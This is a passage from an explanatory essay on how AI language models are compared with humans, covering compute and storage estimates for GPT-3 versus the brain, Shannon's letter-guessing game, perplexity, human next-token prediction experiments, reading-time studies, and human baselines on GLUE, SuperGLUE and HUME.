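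Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses perform about 10^14 operations a second. Most synapses are inactive at any moment, whereas GPT-3 uses every parameter for every token. Ordinary computer chips are built for GPT-3's kind of computation, and he thinks they would need about 100 times as many FLOP to match the synapses. Over a billion seconds, or about 30 years, that comes to 10^25 FLOP for the brain and 10^24 for linguistic cortex. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

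Cannell estimates a person's training data by converting 30 years of speech, reading and inner monologue into tokens. He assumes 3 billion words, two tokens per word and 10 bits per token, which gives 6 × 10^10 bits. His word count is about 270,000 a day, or 285 a minute for 16 hours without a pause, so it must include a lot of inner speech. He calls the result a perhaps unrealistic lower bound, because language areas also receive signals from many other parts of the brain. Counting all those signals gives his upper bound of 10^15 bits. For GPT-3 he uses 500 billion tokens, or 5 × 10^12 bits. OpenAI's dataset contained about that many tokens, but the model processed only about 300 billion during training.

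Cannell later gave a much lower figure for linguistic cortex, 10^21 to 10^22 operations, in a comment under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. One can also divide GPT-3's parameter count by the roughly 150 trillion synapses in the cortex, without converting either to bits. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (2019), the cognitive scientists Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi's best guess was that an English-speaking adult has learned 12.5 million bits about the language itself, most of it word meanings and very little of it grammar.

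| Quantity | GPT-3 | Human reference | GPT-3 as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation, Cannell's table | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 | 30% |
| Training computation, Cannell's later comment | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^21 to 10^22 | 3,000% to 30,000% |
| Storage, against linguistic cortex | 3 × 10^12 bits | 10^14 | 3% |
| Storage, against knowledge of a language | 3 × 10^12 bits | 1.25 × 10^7 | 24,000,000% |
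| Parameters, against synapses in the cortex | 1.75 × 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^14 | 0.12% |
| Training data, against words only | 5 × 10^12 bits | 6 × 10^10 | 8,300% |
| Training data, against all signals | 5 × 10^12 bits | 10^15 | 0.5% |

For GPT-3 alone, the highest percentage is 200 million times the lowest. Most of that spread comes from dividing by different quantities, and little comes from uncertainty about GPT-3. For example, Cannell's two figures for computation differ mainly because the table counts the FLOP that ordinary chips would need to imitate the brain, while the comment counts only the operations that the synapses perform.

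### Capacity and knowledge

The storage figures of 3% and 24 million per cent differ because the smaller one compares capacities, while the larger one divides GPT-3's capacity by a person's knowledge. Capacity limits what a system can learn, but it stays the same however much the system has learned. In a later correction to his post, Byrnes gives the example of a model with 100 billion parameters that has trained on a single token, which has an enormous capacity but knows almost nothing.

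Byrnes tried to estimate knowledge instead. He guessed that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes, and that it held about 100 times as much as any person knows about topics such as grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and insects. That would imply about 10 billion bits for the part of a human cortex that stores such knowledge, and about 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex. By this estimate, GPT-3 had 10,000% of a person's knowledge of the kind found in text.

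Byrnes later thought his limit of 10 gigabytes was too confident. He raised it to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Another reader objected that the method is circular because it assumes that a 2022 model already stores everything human-level language requires. According to Byrnes, Cannell also found the guess implausible, because people can do more than GPT-3 could. Byrnes answered that people's advantage is in working out how to do things they don't yet know how to do, which needn't take more stored information.

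Byrnes's guess is weak as a measurement because nobody has counted what GPT-3 or a person knows about insects. But his account explains why the synapse count may be a poor guide to knowledge. A synapse both stores information and takes part in calculations, so a fact that the brain uses in a thousand calculations might need a thousand synapses. The visual cortex probably has to learn edge detection separately for each patch of the visual field, whereas many vision programs use one set of parameters for the whole image. Language models similarly apply the same parameters at every position in a text. If Byrnes is right, the 0.12% is due more to how brains are built than to how little GPT-3 had learned.

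### Computation per 0.3 seconds of language

Byrnes and Cannell also compared the computation that GPT-3 and the brain need to process a small amount of language. Cannell had argued that the brain spreads information over many synapses because this saves computation. Byrnes replied that, if so, the brain should do much more thinking per FLOP than GPT-3, and he tried to check this.

He took 10^14 FLOP a second as a generous estimate of the brain's computing power and assumed that a tenth of the cortex does the sort of linguistic and conceptual work that GPT-3 does. If a thought takes about 0.3 seconds, as he also assumed, the brain uses 3 × 10^12 FLOP on it. For GPT-3, he counted one forward pass, in which the model reads a token and predicts the next, and one backward pass, in which training adjusts the parameters. He estimated that the two passes together take 3 × 10^11 FLOP and concluded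 that GPT-3 does ten times as much thinking per FLOP as the brain.

Cannell got a different answer from much the same method. He thought the brain might perform only 10^13 operations a second, which leaves 3 × 10^11 for 0.3 seconds of language processing, and he estimated that the two passes through GPT-3 take closer to 8 × 10^11. GPT-3 uses more than twice as much computation as the brain by those figures, but about a quarter as much if Byrnes's figure for the brain is used instead. Cannell concluded that the two are about equal within the uncertainty.

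Cannell's count for GPT-3 is probably the better one. Each parameter takes about two FLOP in the forward pass and about four in the backward pass, so the two passes take around 10^12 FLOP. That would reduce Byrnes's tenfold advantage to about threefold. But using GPT-3, as opposed to training it, requires only the forward pass, which takes about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP, close to the figure Byrnes started with.

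The larger difficulty is with the "thought". Byrnes says only that a double pass through GPT-3 and 0.3 seconds of activity in the language areas seem to him to accomplish vaguely comparable amounts. Speech rates could make this comparison more concrete. At 150 words a minute, a word lasts 0.4 seconds, and a token is on average a little shorter than a word, so each pass covers about as much text as a listener hears in 0.3 seconds. But the listener may also be working out what the speaker wants, or may hardly be paying attention, so equal amounts of text don't guarantee equal amounts of understanding.

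A low percentage in this exchange also counts in the model's favour. If GPT-3 does the same work as the brain with 10% of the computation, it is ten times as efficient. In Cannell's table, by contrast, GPT-3's figure of 30% for training computation suggests that it falls short of linguistic cortex. A reader told that a model has "10% of the brain's computation" therefore needs to know whether the figure measures the computation used or is meant to indicate ability.

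The two men also disagreed about energy. Cannell pointed out that linguistic cortex uses many orders of magnitude less energy than GPT-3 for the same task. Byrnes replied that hardly anyone would care, because the brain runs on about 20 watts, and electricity for a chip that needed a thousand times as much would cost about $2 an hour, still much less than his local minimum wage. Energy has an agreed unit and a true zero, so a ratio of energy per word processed would be sound, but it would compare energy use rather than ability.

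### Does training computation rank systems correctly?

Cannell's main claim is that, for flexible and efficient learning systems, the total computation used during learning predicts capability better than any other simple measure he knows of. His table gives 10^11 operations for a roundworm, 10^17 for a honeybee, 10^19 for a lizard, 2 × 10^21 for a cat, 2 × 10^22 for a raven and 10^25 for a human. For artificial networks, it gives 10^14 for a network that reads handwritten digits, 5 × 10^17 for the 2012 image classifier AlexNet and 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3. Few people would dispute his ranking of the animals, and the networks with more training computation mostly have broader abilities.

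He also explains how a brain and a language model could reach similar ability despite differing so much in size and in the amount of text they learn from. A learner can make up for having less data by having more connections, or the reverse. The brain can add synapses fairly easily but has little time to learn, while developers of language models have plenty of text but limited memory on their chips. So, on his account, the brain resembles a very large model trained on little text, and GPT-3 is a smaller one trained on a lot. This would make both the 3% for storage and the 8,300% for data misleading on their own, and it is the best argument for using training computation instead.

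The idea has worked reasonably well as a forecast. In 2022 Cannell expected AI to reach human-level language ability around 2024, give or take three years. The forecast fits Mahowald and colleagues' 2024 assessment of models' formal competence, but not their assessment of functional competence.

Cannell's ranking has exceptions, some of which are in the table. The largest entry, 5 × 10^28 operations, is for the computers that used to secure the cryptocurrency Ethereum by solving puzzles. They learned nothing from this, and the only capability Cannell lists for them is "Entropy". AlphaGo, which learned to play the board game Go at a professional level, falls between the lizard and the cat, neither of which can play Go. Cannell acknowledges that most of the artificial systems are specialists, so comparing their performance directly is mostly meaningless. Computation seems to rank systems well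 when they learn similar things by similarly efficient methods, and less well otherwise.

### What 500 times linguistic cortex would mean

Cannell goes beyond ranking with a summary formula in which capability is proportional to training computation, so twice the computation should mean twice the capability. The formula can be applied to larger models. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of any model's training computation was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. That is 500 times Cannell's figure for linguistic cortex and 50 times his figure for the whole human brain. Using the lower figures from his comment, it is 50,000 to 500,000 times the figure for linguistic cortex.

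It is hard to find anything in language that Grok 4 could do 500 times as well as a person. On the invented test, where people score 90%, even a perfect score is less than twice as high. If a person knows 40,000 words, a system with 500 times that vocabulary would know 20 million, far more than any English dictionary contains. A model could conceivably make 500 times fewer mistakes, getting one question in 5,000 wrong where people get one in 10 wrong. But a FLOP count doesn't imply that result, and someone would have to give the model the test to find out whether it does that well.

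Counting tenfold increases instead of FLOP gives less extreme numbers. Linguistic cortex is 13 tenfold steps above the roundworm and Grok 4 is 15.7 steps above it, which puts Grok 4 at 121% of linguistic cortex. Starting from the honeybee instead gives 139%. As with degrees Celsius, the percentage depends on where one puts the zero, and neither animal is an obvious choice for zero language.

Developers also train current models on mathematics and computer code, which people process largely outside the brain's language network. Comparing all of a model's training with that network alone therefore overstates the ratio, though using the whole brain would include the areas that handle vision and movement.

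"500 times" has a clear meaning when it describes resources. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP costs 500 times as much as one of 10^24 at the same price per FLOP, and takes 500 times as long on the same chips. Someone planning a data centre could safely use that ratio.

### A child's words and a model's

Training data looks like a more natural basis for comparison, since children and models both learn from words. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) states that a 13-year-old may have encountered 100 million words and that Meta's Llama-3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The paper describes the gap as three to four orders of magnitude, but its figures differ by a factor of 150,000, which is more than five orders of magnitude. At about three-quarters of a word per token, Llama-3 was trained on roughly 110,000 times as many words as the child may have encountered.

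The number of words a learner has taken in measures its input rather than its ability, and a learner that needs fewer words for the same result is the better learner. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, about 2,250 times as many as a 13-year-old has encountered, and Llama-3 was trained on 50 times as many as GPT-3. If language ability were proportional to data, Llama-3 would have 50 times GPT-3's ability and a 13-year-old would have 0.0009% of Llama-3's, which is implausible given how well 13-year-olds can hold a conversation.

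The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, is an annual competition to train language models on limited text. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), entrants use fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a smaller category, and the organisers test the models mainly on grammar. The organisers aim to find cheaper ways of training and to make experiments on models more informative about people by reducing the differences between the two. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes 100 million words as roughly what an English-speaking child receives by the age of about 12. That is about 23,000 words a day, less than a tenth of the daily rate in Cannell's estimate.

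The small model that Mahowald and colleagues cite was trained on around a hundred-thousandth as much text as Llama-3, yet it came within three points of the human score on grammar. This is good evidence that most of a large model's training text isn't needed for basic grammar. The additional text presumably helps with other things, such as facts about the world, which the grammar test doesn't measure.

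The comparison with a child is less exact than the matching word counts suggest. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), entrants in the standard categories may go through their text ten times, so a model can read up to a billion words. They may also use any number of FLOP. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the data in the first year's collections was language a child might plausibly encounter, and much of the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. Children also hear tone of voice, see what people are pointing at and get answers when they speak. Cannell's two data figures differ so widely partly because only one includes such signals.

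The best entries don't necessarily learn as children do. The 2025 organisers ranked models separately on language tasks and on how humanlike they were. Unlike a child learning to talk, the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word category learns by filling in hidden words, and it changes which words it hides as training proceeds. The result still helps to show how much text is enough, much as Carlsmith's report estimates how much computation is enough.

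Training data can supply one sound percentage, a model's learning efficiency relative to children's. Suppose children reach 85% on a grammar test after hearing 50 million words, and a model reaches the same score after reading 100 million. The model needed twice as many words, so it is 50% as efficient as the children on that test. The ratio has a clear meaning because words are countable and zero words is a true zero. To measure it, researchers would have to give children and models the same test and record how much language each child had heard.

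Even then, the percentage would apply only to the chosen score. A model might learn common patterns such as plural endings from fewer words than a child needs, but require far more for rarer constructions, so it could be ahead of the child at a score of 70% and behind at 95%. The percentage could also depend on the language, since a model that learns English efficiently may need many more words of Chinese. The challenge used only English training text until this year, when *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new category that covers English, Dutch and Chinese.

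## Is predicting the next word a fair common test?

Counts of synapses, FLOP and training words measure a system's resources. Stating its ability as a percentage requires a test that people and models can both take, and predicting the next word looks like a natural choice. Developers train language models on this task, so the test is at least fair to the models. People can take it too, since most English speakers can complete "bread and ...". Nobody has to write questions or agree on the answers, because any text can serve as the test and the right answer is the word its author wrote.

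### Shannon's guessing game

People took a version of this test long before language models did. Claude Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* describes a game in which a player guesses a text one letter at a time, trying each letter until they get it right. In one passage of 102 letters and spaces, the player got 79 right on the first guess and 8 on the second, and needed more than five guesses for only 8.

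Shannon wanted to know how much information English text contains. He imagined giving the list of guess counts, without the text, to an identical twin of the player. The twin would make the same guesses in the same order, so a count of 5 would mean that the twin's fifth guess was right. The twin could rebuild the passage from the counts, which therefore contain as much information as the passage. Most of the counts are ones, so they can be written compactly.

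One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits. Players who could see the previous 100 letters guessed the next one correctly on the first try 80% of the time. Shannon used the number of guesses they needed to estimate that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

Shannon was estimating a property of English, and he used human players because they were the best predictors he had. In the main experiment, they could consult a dictionary and tables of common letter combinations. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how well an ordinary reader predicts, though people have since used them that way.

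### Surprisal and perplexity

Counting guesses doesn't capture how confident a predictor was. Researchers who work with language models use surprisal, which depends on the probability the predictor gave to the word that actually came:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

A word given a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word given 1/64 has 6 bits. Perplexity turns the average surprisal back into a number of words:

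perplexity = 2^(average surprisal)

Suppose a predictor gives the four words of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64. The surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 6 bits. They average 3 bits, so the perplexity is 2³, or 8. On average the predictor did as well as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

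A model's perplexity is easy to calculate because the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. People can't give a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so human perplexity is hard to measure.

### Where the human figure of 12 came from

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 included graphs of average surprisal falling steadily as the models got larger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked on an online forum where human level would be on those graphs. He suspected that predicting internet text as well as a person might require human-level general intelligence. If so, the point where the curve crossed human level could be used to forecast when such AI would arrive.

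The answers conflicted. The writer Gwern, whose description of GPT-2 as near human level had prompted the question, guessed that GPT-3's error was still about twice a person's. Another commenter converted GPT-3's results to bits per letter and concluded that it was already better than people. A third cited a presentation by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, which gave perplexities of 35.8 for GPT-2, 20.5 for GPT-3 and 12 for humans.

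Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the figure of 12 to a 2017 paper by Shen and colleagues. In that study, people rated sentences from 0 ("clearly inhuman") to 3 ("clearly human") but did not predict any words. Shen and colleagues divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s to get a score, then fitted a curve relating this score to perplexity across the language models of the time. They got the figure for humans by extending the curve far beyond the best of those models, a small network of an older type.

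The two figures also came from different collections of text. GPT-3's 20.5 was for the Penn Treebank, and the human 12 was for the One Billion Word Benchmark. Shlegeris and colleagues consider this a small problem, since GPT-2 did only slightly worse on the second than on the first. The extrapolation is the serious problem, and it leaves the human 12 with very little support.

### From perplexity to a percentage

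Even reliable perplexities for people and a model would not give a single percentage. Suppose people had a perplexity of 12 and the model had 20 on the same text, with a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

| Measure | People | Model | Model's share of the human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (people's divided by the model's) | 12 | 20 | 60% |
| Bits per word (people's divided by the model's) | 3.58 | 4.32 | 83% |
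| Bits gained over blind guessing | 12.02 | 11.29 | 94% |
| Bits above the lowest possible, if that is 3 (people's divided by the model's) | 0.58 | 1.32 | 44% |

The first two rows contain the same information, since bits per word are the logarithm of perplexity. The third row's baseline is someone who knows no English and gives all 50,000 words the same probability, which makes their surprisal 15.61 bits per word. People reduce that by 12.02 bits and the model reduces it by 11.29, or 94% as much. Shannon estimated a surprisal of 11.82 bits per word for someone who knows only how common each word is. Using his figure as the baseline would change the 94% to 91%.

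No predictor could get surprisal down to zero, because writers make choices that nothing earlier in the text determines. The last row therefore assumes that the best possible predictor would still average 3 bits, which puts people 0.58 bits above the minimum and the model 1.32 bits above it. The 3 is an invented figure. Nobody knows the real minimum, and Shannon's upper estimate for English is more than twice his lower one.

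As with test scores, the purpose can determine which of these figures to use. A predictor can be used to compress text, and the file size depends on its average surprisal. A file compressed with the model's predictions would take 4.32 bits per word, about 21% more than one compressed with the predictions of Shannon's imaginary twin. For someone paying for storage, 83% is the right figure because it measures how well the model compresses text.

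### Sixty people against GPT-3

Shlegeris and colleagues also measured human prediction directly, using two online games they built with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The players were members of a Facebook group and staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory where some of the researchers worked.

In the first game, 60 people earned $30 an hour for guessing the next token of a random passage. After each guess, the website revealed the right token and the player guessed the one after it. The players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same text, or 193% of the human score. A model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, scored higher than every player.

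Practice made little difference in the time the players had. Seven of them guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

The unfamiliar tokens made a difference, because players hadn't learned where GPT-2's vocabulary splits words into fragments. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They couldn't tell how much of the change was due to the fragments, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do. But GPT-2 also did better than people in an earlier experiment on a podcast transcript, where it was right 36% of the time and the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time.

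### Inferring perplexity from bets

Accuracy counts only the first guess, so the second game was designed to estimate perplexity. The 54 players saw the start of a text and two possible next tokens, the real one and one generated by GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Players gave the probability that the first token was the real one, choosing from eleven values from 1% to 99%, and gained or lost points depending on the answer.

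Suppose the text is "She poured the" and the real next word is "tea". A player who bets 80% on "tea" against "coffee" thinks "coffee" is a quarter as likely as "tea". Suppose the player's other bets imply that "milk" is a quarter as likely as "tea" and "wine" is half as likely, and no other words are possible. These ratios, plus 1 for "tea", add up to 2. The player's probability for "tea" is the inverse of that sum, 1/2, so its surprisal is 1 bit.

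With 50,000 possible tokens, this would take about 50,000 questions for each word of text. The researchers instead asked about only a few rivals, drawn from GPT-2 small because it mostly suggests likely ones. They then corrected the sum by giving more weight to rivals that GPT-2 small would rarely suggest. They also designed the scoring so that players would do best by stating how likely they thought each word was, not by guessing which one a machine had produced.

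People had a higher measured perplexity than the models. But the method assumes that all players share the same probabilities and bet as well as they can, and it uses only 120 places in the texts. It tends to underestimate everyone's perplexity, because the rivals that would add most to the sum may never be drawn. It could also make people look worse than they are. Someone who bets 99% whenever they are 90% sure, and is right 90% of the time, averages 0.68 bits of surprisal on those bets, while betting 90% would give 0.47 bits with the same knowledge. Some players also found the scoring hard to understand.

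The team had first announced the results in a forum post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, signed Buck, Fabien and Lawrence. In it, they reported that people had lost even to a two-layer toy model. After peer reviewers asked for further analysis, Fabien Roger wrote there that the original results were slightly overstated. He was still confident that people lose to the smallest models used in practice to generate text. According to the paper, some people might beat models as large as 1.3 billion parameters with enough practice.

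The post also compared the result with Shannon's estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 7 to 60 per token. That is better than the team's players managed. Shannon's players, his wife Mary and the engineer B. M. Oliver, may have been better at the game or had more practice. A commenter, Matthew Barnett, pointed out that later researchers who had people bet on the next letter got higher estimates than Shannon's, in line with the team's.

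### Is the game fair to people?

In most of the objections under the post, commenters accepted the scores but questioned what they measured. One noted that the people AlphaGo beat at Go had trained for years and were the best of a large population, whereas nobody has trained for years to predict tokens. The team granted that it would be interesting to see how good people could get if this were a competitive sport. They guessed that the best people would still lose to GPT-3, but were unsure about GPT-2.

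Another commenter thought the main problem was reporting predictions, not lack of practice. The brain's language areas may predict words very well without the person being able to report those predictions as guesses or percentages, whereas a language model gives its probabilities directly. If GPT-3 had to play the same game with a camera, a robot arm and a mouse, it would do terribly, but nobody would conclude that it was bad at predicting text. Others answered that a calculator is better at arithmetic than people even though it doesn't have to read the numbers off a page. That is a good answer for anyone who wants the predictions, but it doesn't help in comparing the brain's language processing with the model's.

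Another objection is that perplexity rewards predicting the exact wording, even when this doesn't reflect better understanding. One person who tried the game guessed "deserved" when the word was "earned", and "drive" when it was "dedication". Both guesses count as wrong, though they show a good grasp of the meaning. A model can get a lower perplexity by learning which of two near-synonyms is more common in a certain kind of article, without understanding anything more. People have little reason to learn such things, since a listener who gets the gist can ignore the exact wording.

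Buck and colleagues largely agreed, writing that next-token prediction is substantially about guessing sentence structure and word choice, a skill of little use in most applications. They used the same point to explain why GPT-2 could beat people at prediction but wrote much worse. A writer needs only one good way to continue a sentence, whereas a predictor has to give a suitable probability to every way someone else might have continued it.

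Barnett suggested calling a model human-level when judges can no longer tell long passages of its text from human writing, not when it matches people at predicting the next word. If engineers trained a robot to play tennis by having it predict a professional's next muscle movement, he argued, people would judge it by its tennis. The team replied that they had set out to compare people and models on the task the models are trained for, and that quality of writing was a separate matter.

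Another commenter objected that if the aim of Barnett's test is to produce what people produce, people are perfect at it by definition and no model could score above 100%. Next-word prediction has no such limit. Another forum post, *quick thoughts on language models*, explains that an ideal predictor would model the thoughts behind a text closely enough to give the writer's next word the highest probability possible, which is far beyond what people can do.

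### What reading times add

Reading experiments avoid the difficulty of getting people to report their predictions by guessing or betting. People read a predictable word faster than an unexpected one, and researchers can measure the difference by tracking eye movements or by having people press a key to reveal each word.

To study the effect, researchers need to know how predictable each word is. They traditionally ask many people to complete a sentence and count the answers, but this method fails for rare words. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example "I purchased a ...", where measuring the difference in probability between two words that hardly anyone would supply would take many millions of people. A language model gives both probabilities immediately, so researchers began using its surprisal to predict reading times.

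At first, language models that were better at predicting words also gave better predictions of people's reading times. From about 2022, with more powerful models, the relationship reversed. Oh and Linzen show this across a wide range of models, using two sets of recordings, one of people reading articles and short stories and the other of people reading newspaper editorials. Oh and William Schuler had earlier found that the fit to reading times was best after about two billion tokens of training, a tiny fraction of the 15 trillion used for Llama-3.

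Oh and Linzen's explanation is that models now predict some words better than readers do. One of the two causes they give is memory of the training text. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model gives "Tupelo" a high probability, while many readers never learned his birthplace or have forgotten it. Large models predict such names much better than readers do, and the gap grows with the size of the model. Training a model on some biology or physics text improves its predictions of reading times for experts in those fields, but too much of this training makes the predictions worse.

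The second cause is memory of the preceding words. Most current models have access to every earlier word in a text, and their memory of those words doesn't fade. When a passage repeats, they give the repeated words a probability close to 1, while people predict them less accurately. Readers also slow down at "ate" in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", because they have lost track of which animal did the eating. The models' surprisal doesn't rise enough at that word to account for the delay.

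The evidence for the second cause is more mixed. Several groups have improved the fit to reading times by restricting a model's access to earlier words, but in a 2025 study by Thamma and Heilbron, giving models a human-like fading memory made the fit worse. Oh and Linzen themselves call the existing evidence preliminary, because most of it comes from ordinary texts, and they want experiments that control what readers know and have to remember.

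These findings bear on the idea that the brain predicts far better than people can report. If the brain predicted text as well as a large model, we would expect people to read names faster when the model predicts them easily, and they don't. The brain could still make better predictions that don't affect reading speed, but the reading times provide no evidence of them.

### What passing people on this test shows

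Small models have probably been better than people at predicting web text for years, but this shows only that they are better at that task. Kokotajlo asked where human level falls on GPT-3's graphs, and the rough answer is somewhere among the small models, well before GPT-3. This counts against the suspicion that made him ask, that matching people at this task requires human-level general intelligence, because a network with 125 million parameters would then have it.

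So the human score is a poor milestone for language ability. GPT-3 was well past it and still had trouble adding three-digit numbers. Much of what makes later models useful came after that point, through better prediction or further training.

A prediction test could measure understanding better if it used only words that depend on the meaning of a whole passage. LAMBADA, a benchmark from before GPT-3, does this. OpenAI reported a human perplexity of about 1 to 2 on it, compared with 3 for GPT-3 when given no worked examples, so people did better. But Shlegeris and colleagues note that OpenAI cited no source for the human figure and probably inferred it from how the benchmark was made. Its creators kept only passages for which human testers supplied the right word, so the selection ensured a nearly perfect human score.

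## What do human scores on language tests show?

Researchers have paid people to take many of the language tests given to models, though not LAMBADA. The result is a human baseline, the score that a stated group of people obtained under stated conditions. Most claims that a model has reached or passed human level use one. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, note that machine-learning researchers by convention call a problem solved once the best system, working alone, beats the human baseline. They object that this convention steers developers towards systems that replace people instead of working with them. The convention also relies heavily on a score that depends on who took the test and how.

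### How GLUE got its human score

GLUE is a collection of nine English tests from 2018. One task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, and a second is to say whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The best model's average score rose from 70.0 when GLUE appeared to 83.9 in May 2019. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) wanted to know how much room for improvement was left.

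The test-takers were non-experts hired through an online platform. They practised each task on 20 examples and had to get 65% right to continue. This was a low bar, especially as they could change their answers after seeing the right ones. Pay averaged $7.60 an hour for practice and $17 for the test. Five workers answered each question, with up to 500 questions per task, and for most tasks the most common answer counted as the human answer. Marked against the official answers, the human answers scored an average of 87.1.

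Combining several people's answers by majority vote raises the score. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. A model that scores 85% would then be at 106% of the average person's score but 90% of the group's. Real people tend to miss the same questions, so voting helps them less.

Scores also depend on practice. On the Quora task, the best model got 89.6% right and people got 80.4%. But the model had trained on 364,000 pairs of questions with the official answers, while the people had seen 20. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write instructions that matched those answers, so the model had probably learned, in part, which questions the dataset's makers counted as equivalent. When Nangia and Bowman trained another model, Google's BERT, on only 500 of the pairs, its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 75.4%, below the human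 score.

The workers' expertise also affected the scores. One GLUE task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Random guessing scores 0 on average, and perfect agreement with the official answers scores 100. The crowdworkers scored 66.4. In an earlier study, linguistics PhD students scored 71.3 on a different sample of the sentences. The best model scored 65.4, which is 98% of the workers' score and 92% of the students'. Nangia and Bowman call their baseline conservative and say people with more training could do better.

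### SuperGLUE and the "superhuman" claims

With so little room left on GLUE, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) released SuperGLUE, a harder collection of ten tasks, the same year. They estimated human performance on six of the tasks by testing crowdworkers, whom they paid $23.75 an hour. They gave the workers up to 30 practice examples, kept those who did at least as well as the median worker, and took the majority answer from five workers. For the other four tasks, they used human scores from earlier papers. By 2023, the human baseline had dropped to eighth place on SuperGLUE's leaderboard and 23rd on GLUE's.

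*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined the human scores behind claims that models outperform people. On almost all the SuperGLUE language tasks, people and models had answered different sets of questions. The human score on one yes/no task was based on 100 questions, about 3% of those given to models. The human score for judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences was an average of individual scores, while most of the others came from majority votes. Workers on one reading task earned $3.60 an hour.

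Some of the official answers were also wrong. One question asks what causes changes in the motion of a moving object. The answer key marks "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. A careful reader would judge both answers the same way and lose a mark. This question comes from the reading task where the models had their largest lead, 7.8 points.

Declerck and colleagues also questioned what the models' scores meant. BERT had come close to human accuracy at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, partly by relying on superficial cues such as particular words. On questions designed so that those cues didn't help, its accuracy fell to chance or below. Another model, BART, got 76% on a set of factual questions, but under 2% on those where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

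They conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman ability, and that the same flawed comparisons couldn't show that people were better either. The record scores came from models trained specially for these tasks. ChatGPT, which had no such training, did much worse at the time, scoring 58% on a two-choice test of common sense on which the human baseline is 100%.

### When people disagree with the answer key

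A model can score far above 100% of the human score on a test whose answer key most people disagree with. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) had 117 people answer questions from nine benchmarks of social, moral and common-sense judgement. Participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time on average, but only 45% of the time on a test of telling supportive language from unsupportive, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The official label for the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is unsupportive, but participants gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

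A model that reproduced every official answer would get 143% of the human score across the nine benchmarks and 222% on the supportiveness test, without needing to understand support better than anyone. The participants answered with a slider instead of picking an option, so they might have scored somewhat differently on the tests in the form models take. Where no answer is objectively right, Ying and colleagues recommend comparing models with the full distribution of people's answers.

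### People against embedding models

The most detailed recent comparison is *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which tested embedding models. These models turn a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search engines use them to find relevant pages. They don't write text, though several are adapted from language models.

The tests covered four kinds of task: sorting texts into given categories, grouping texts by topic, rating how similar two sentences are, and ranking documents by relevance to a query. There were 26 combinations of task and language, across five languages. People averaged 77.6, behind three of the 13 models. The best model averaged 80.1.

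The human scores came from three of the paper's co-authors, all men aged 20 to 35 with experience in language technology. Two of them did each English task, and one did each task in another language, with 20 to 50 items per task. The models were scored on the same items, which makes the comparison fairer than SuperGLUE's. However, a baseline from three specialists is weak evidence of how people in general would score.

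| Task | People | Best model | Best model's share of the human score | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Arabic sentences | 67.5 | 40.9 | 61% | Only one annotator |
| Sentiment of Arabic texts | 95.0 | 77.5 | 82% | Only one annotator |
| Similarity of English sentences | 83.1 | 88.5 | 106% | Moderate |
| Ranking English documents | 87.2 | 96.4 | 111% | High |
| Grouping research papers by field | 49.2 | 84.6 | 172% | None beyond chance |

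El Assadi and colleagues found that models did best relative to people where the annotators disagreed most. In the last row, the two annotators' groupings of research papers agreed no more than random groupings would. A paper about learning from sound and video together could reasonably go under computer vision, machine learning or audio, but the answer key follows the categories of the website the papers came from.

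Another task was to name the emotion in a short message. The annotators chose the same emotion for only 52% of the messages. When two people choose different emotions, at most one of them can be right, so two people who agree on 52% of messages can't average more than 76% with any answer key. The annotators actually scored 45.8%.

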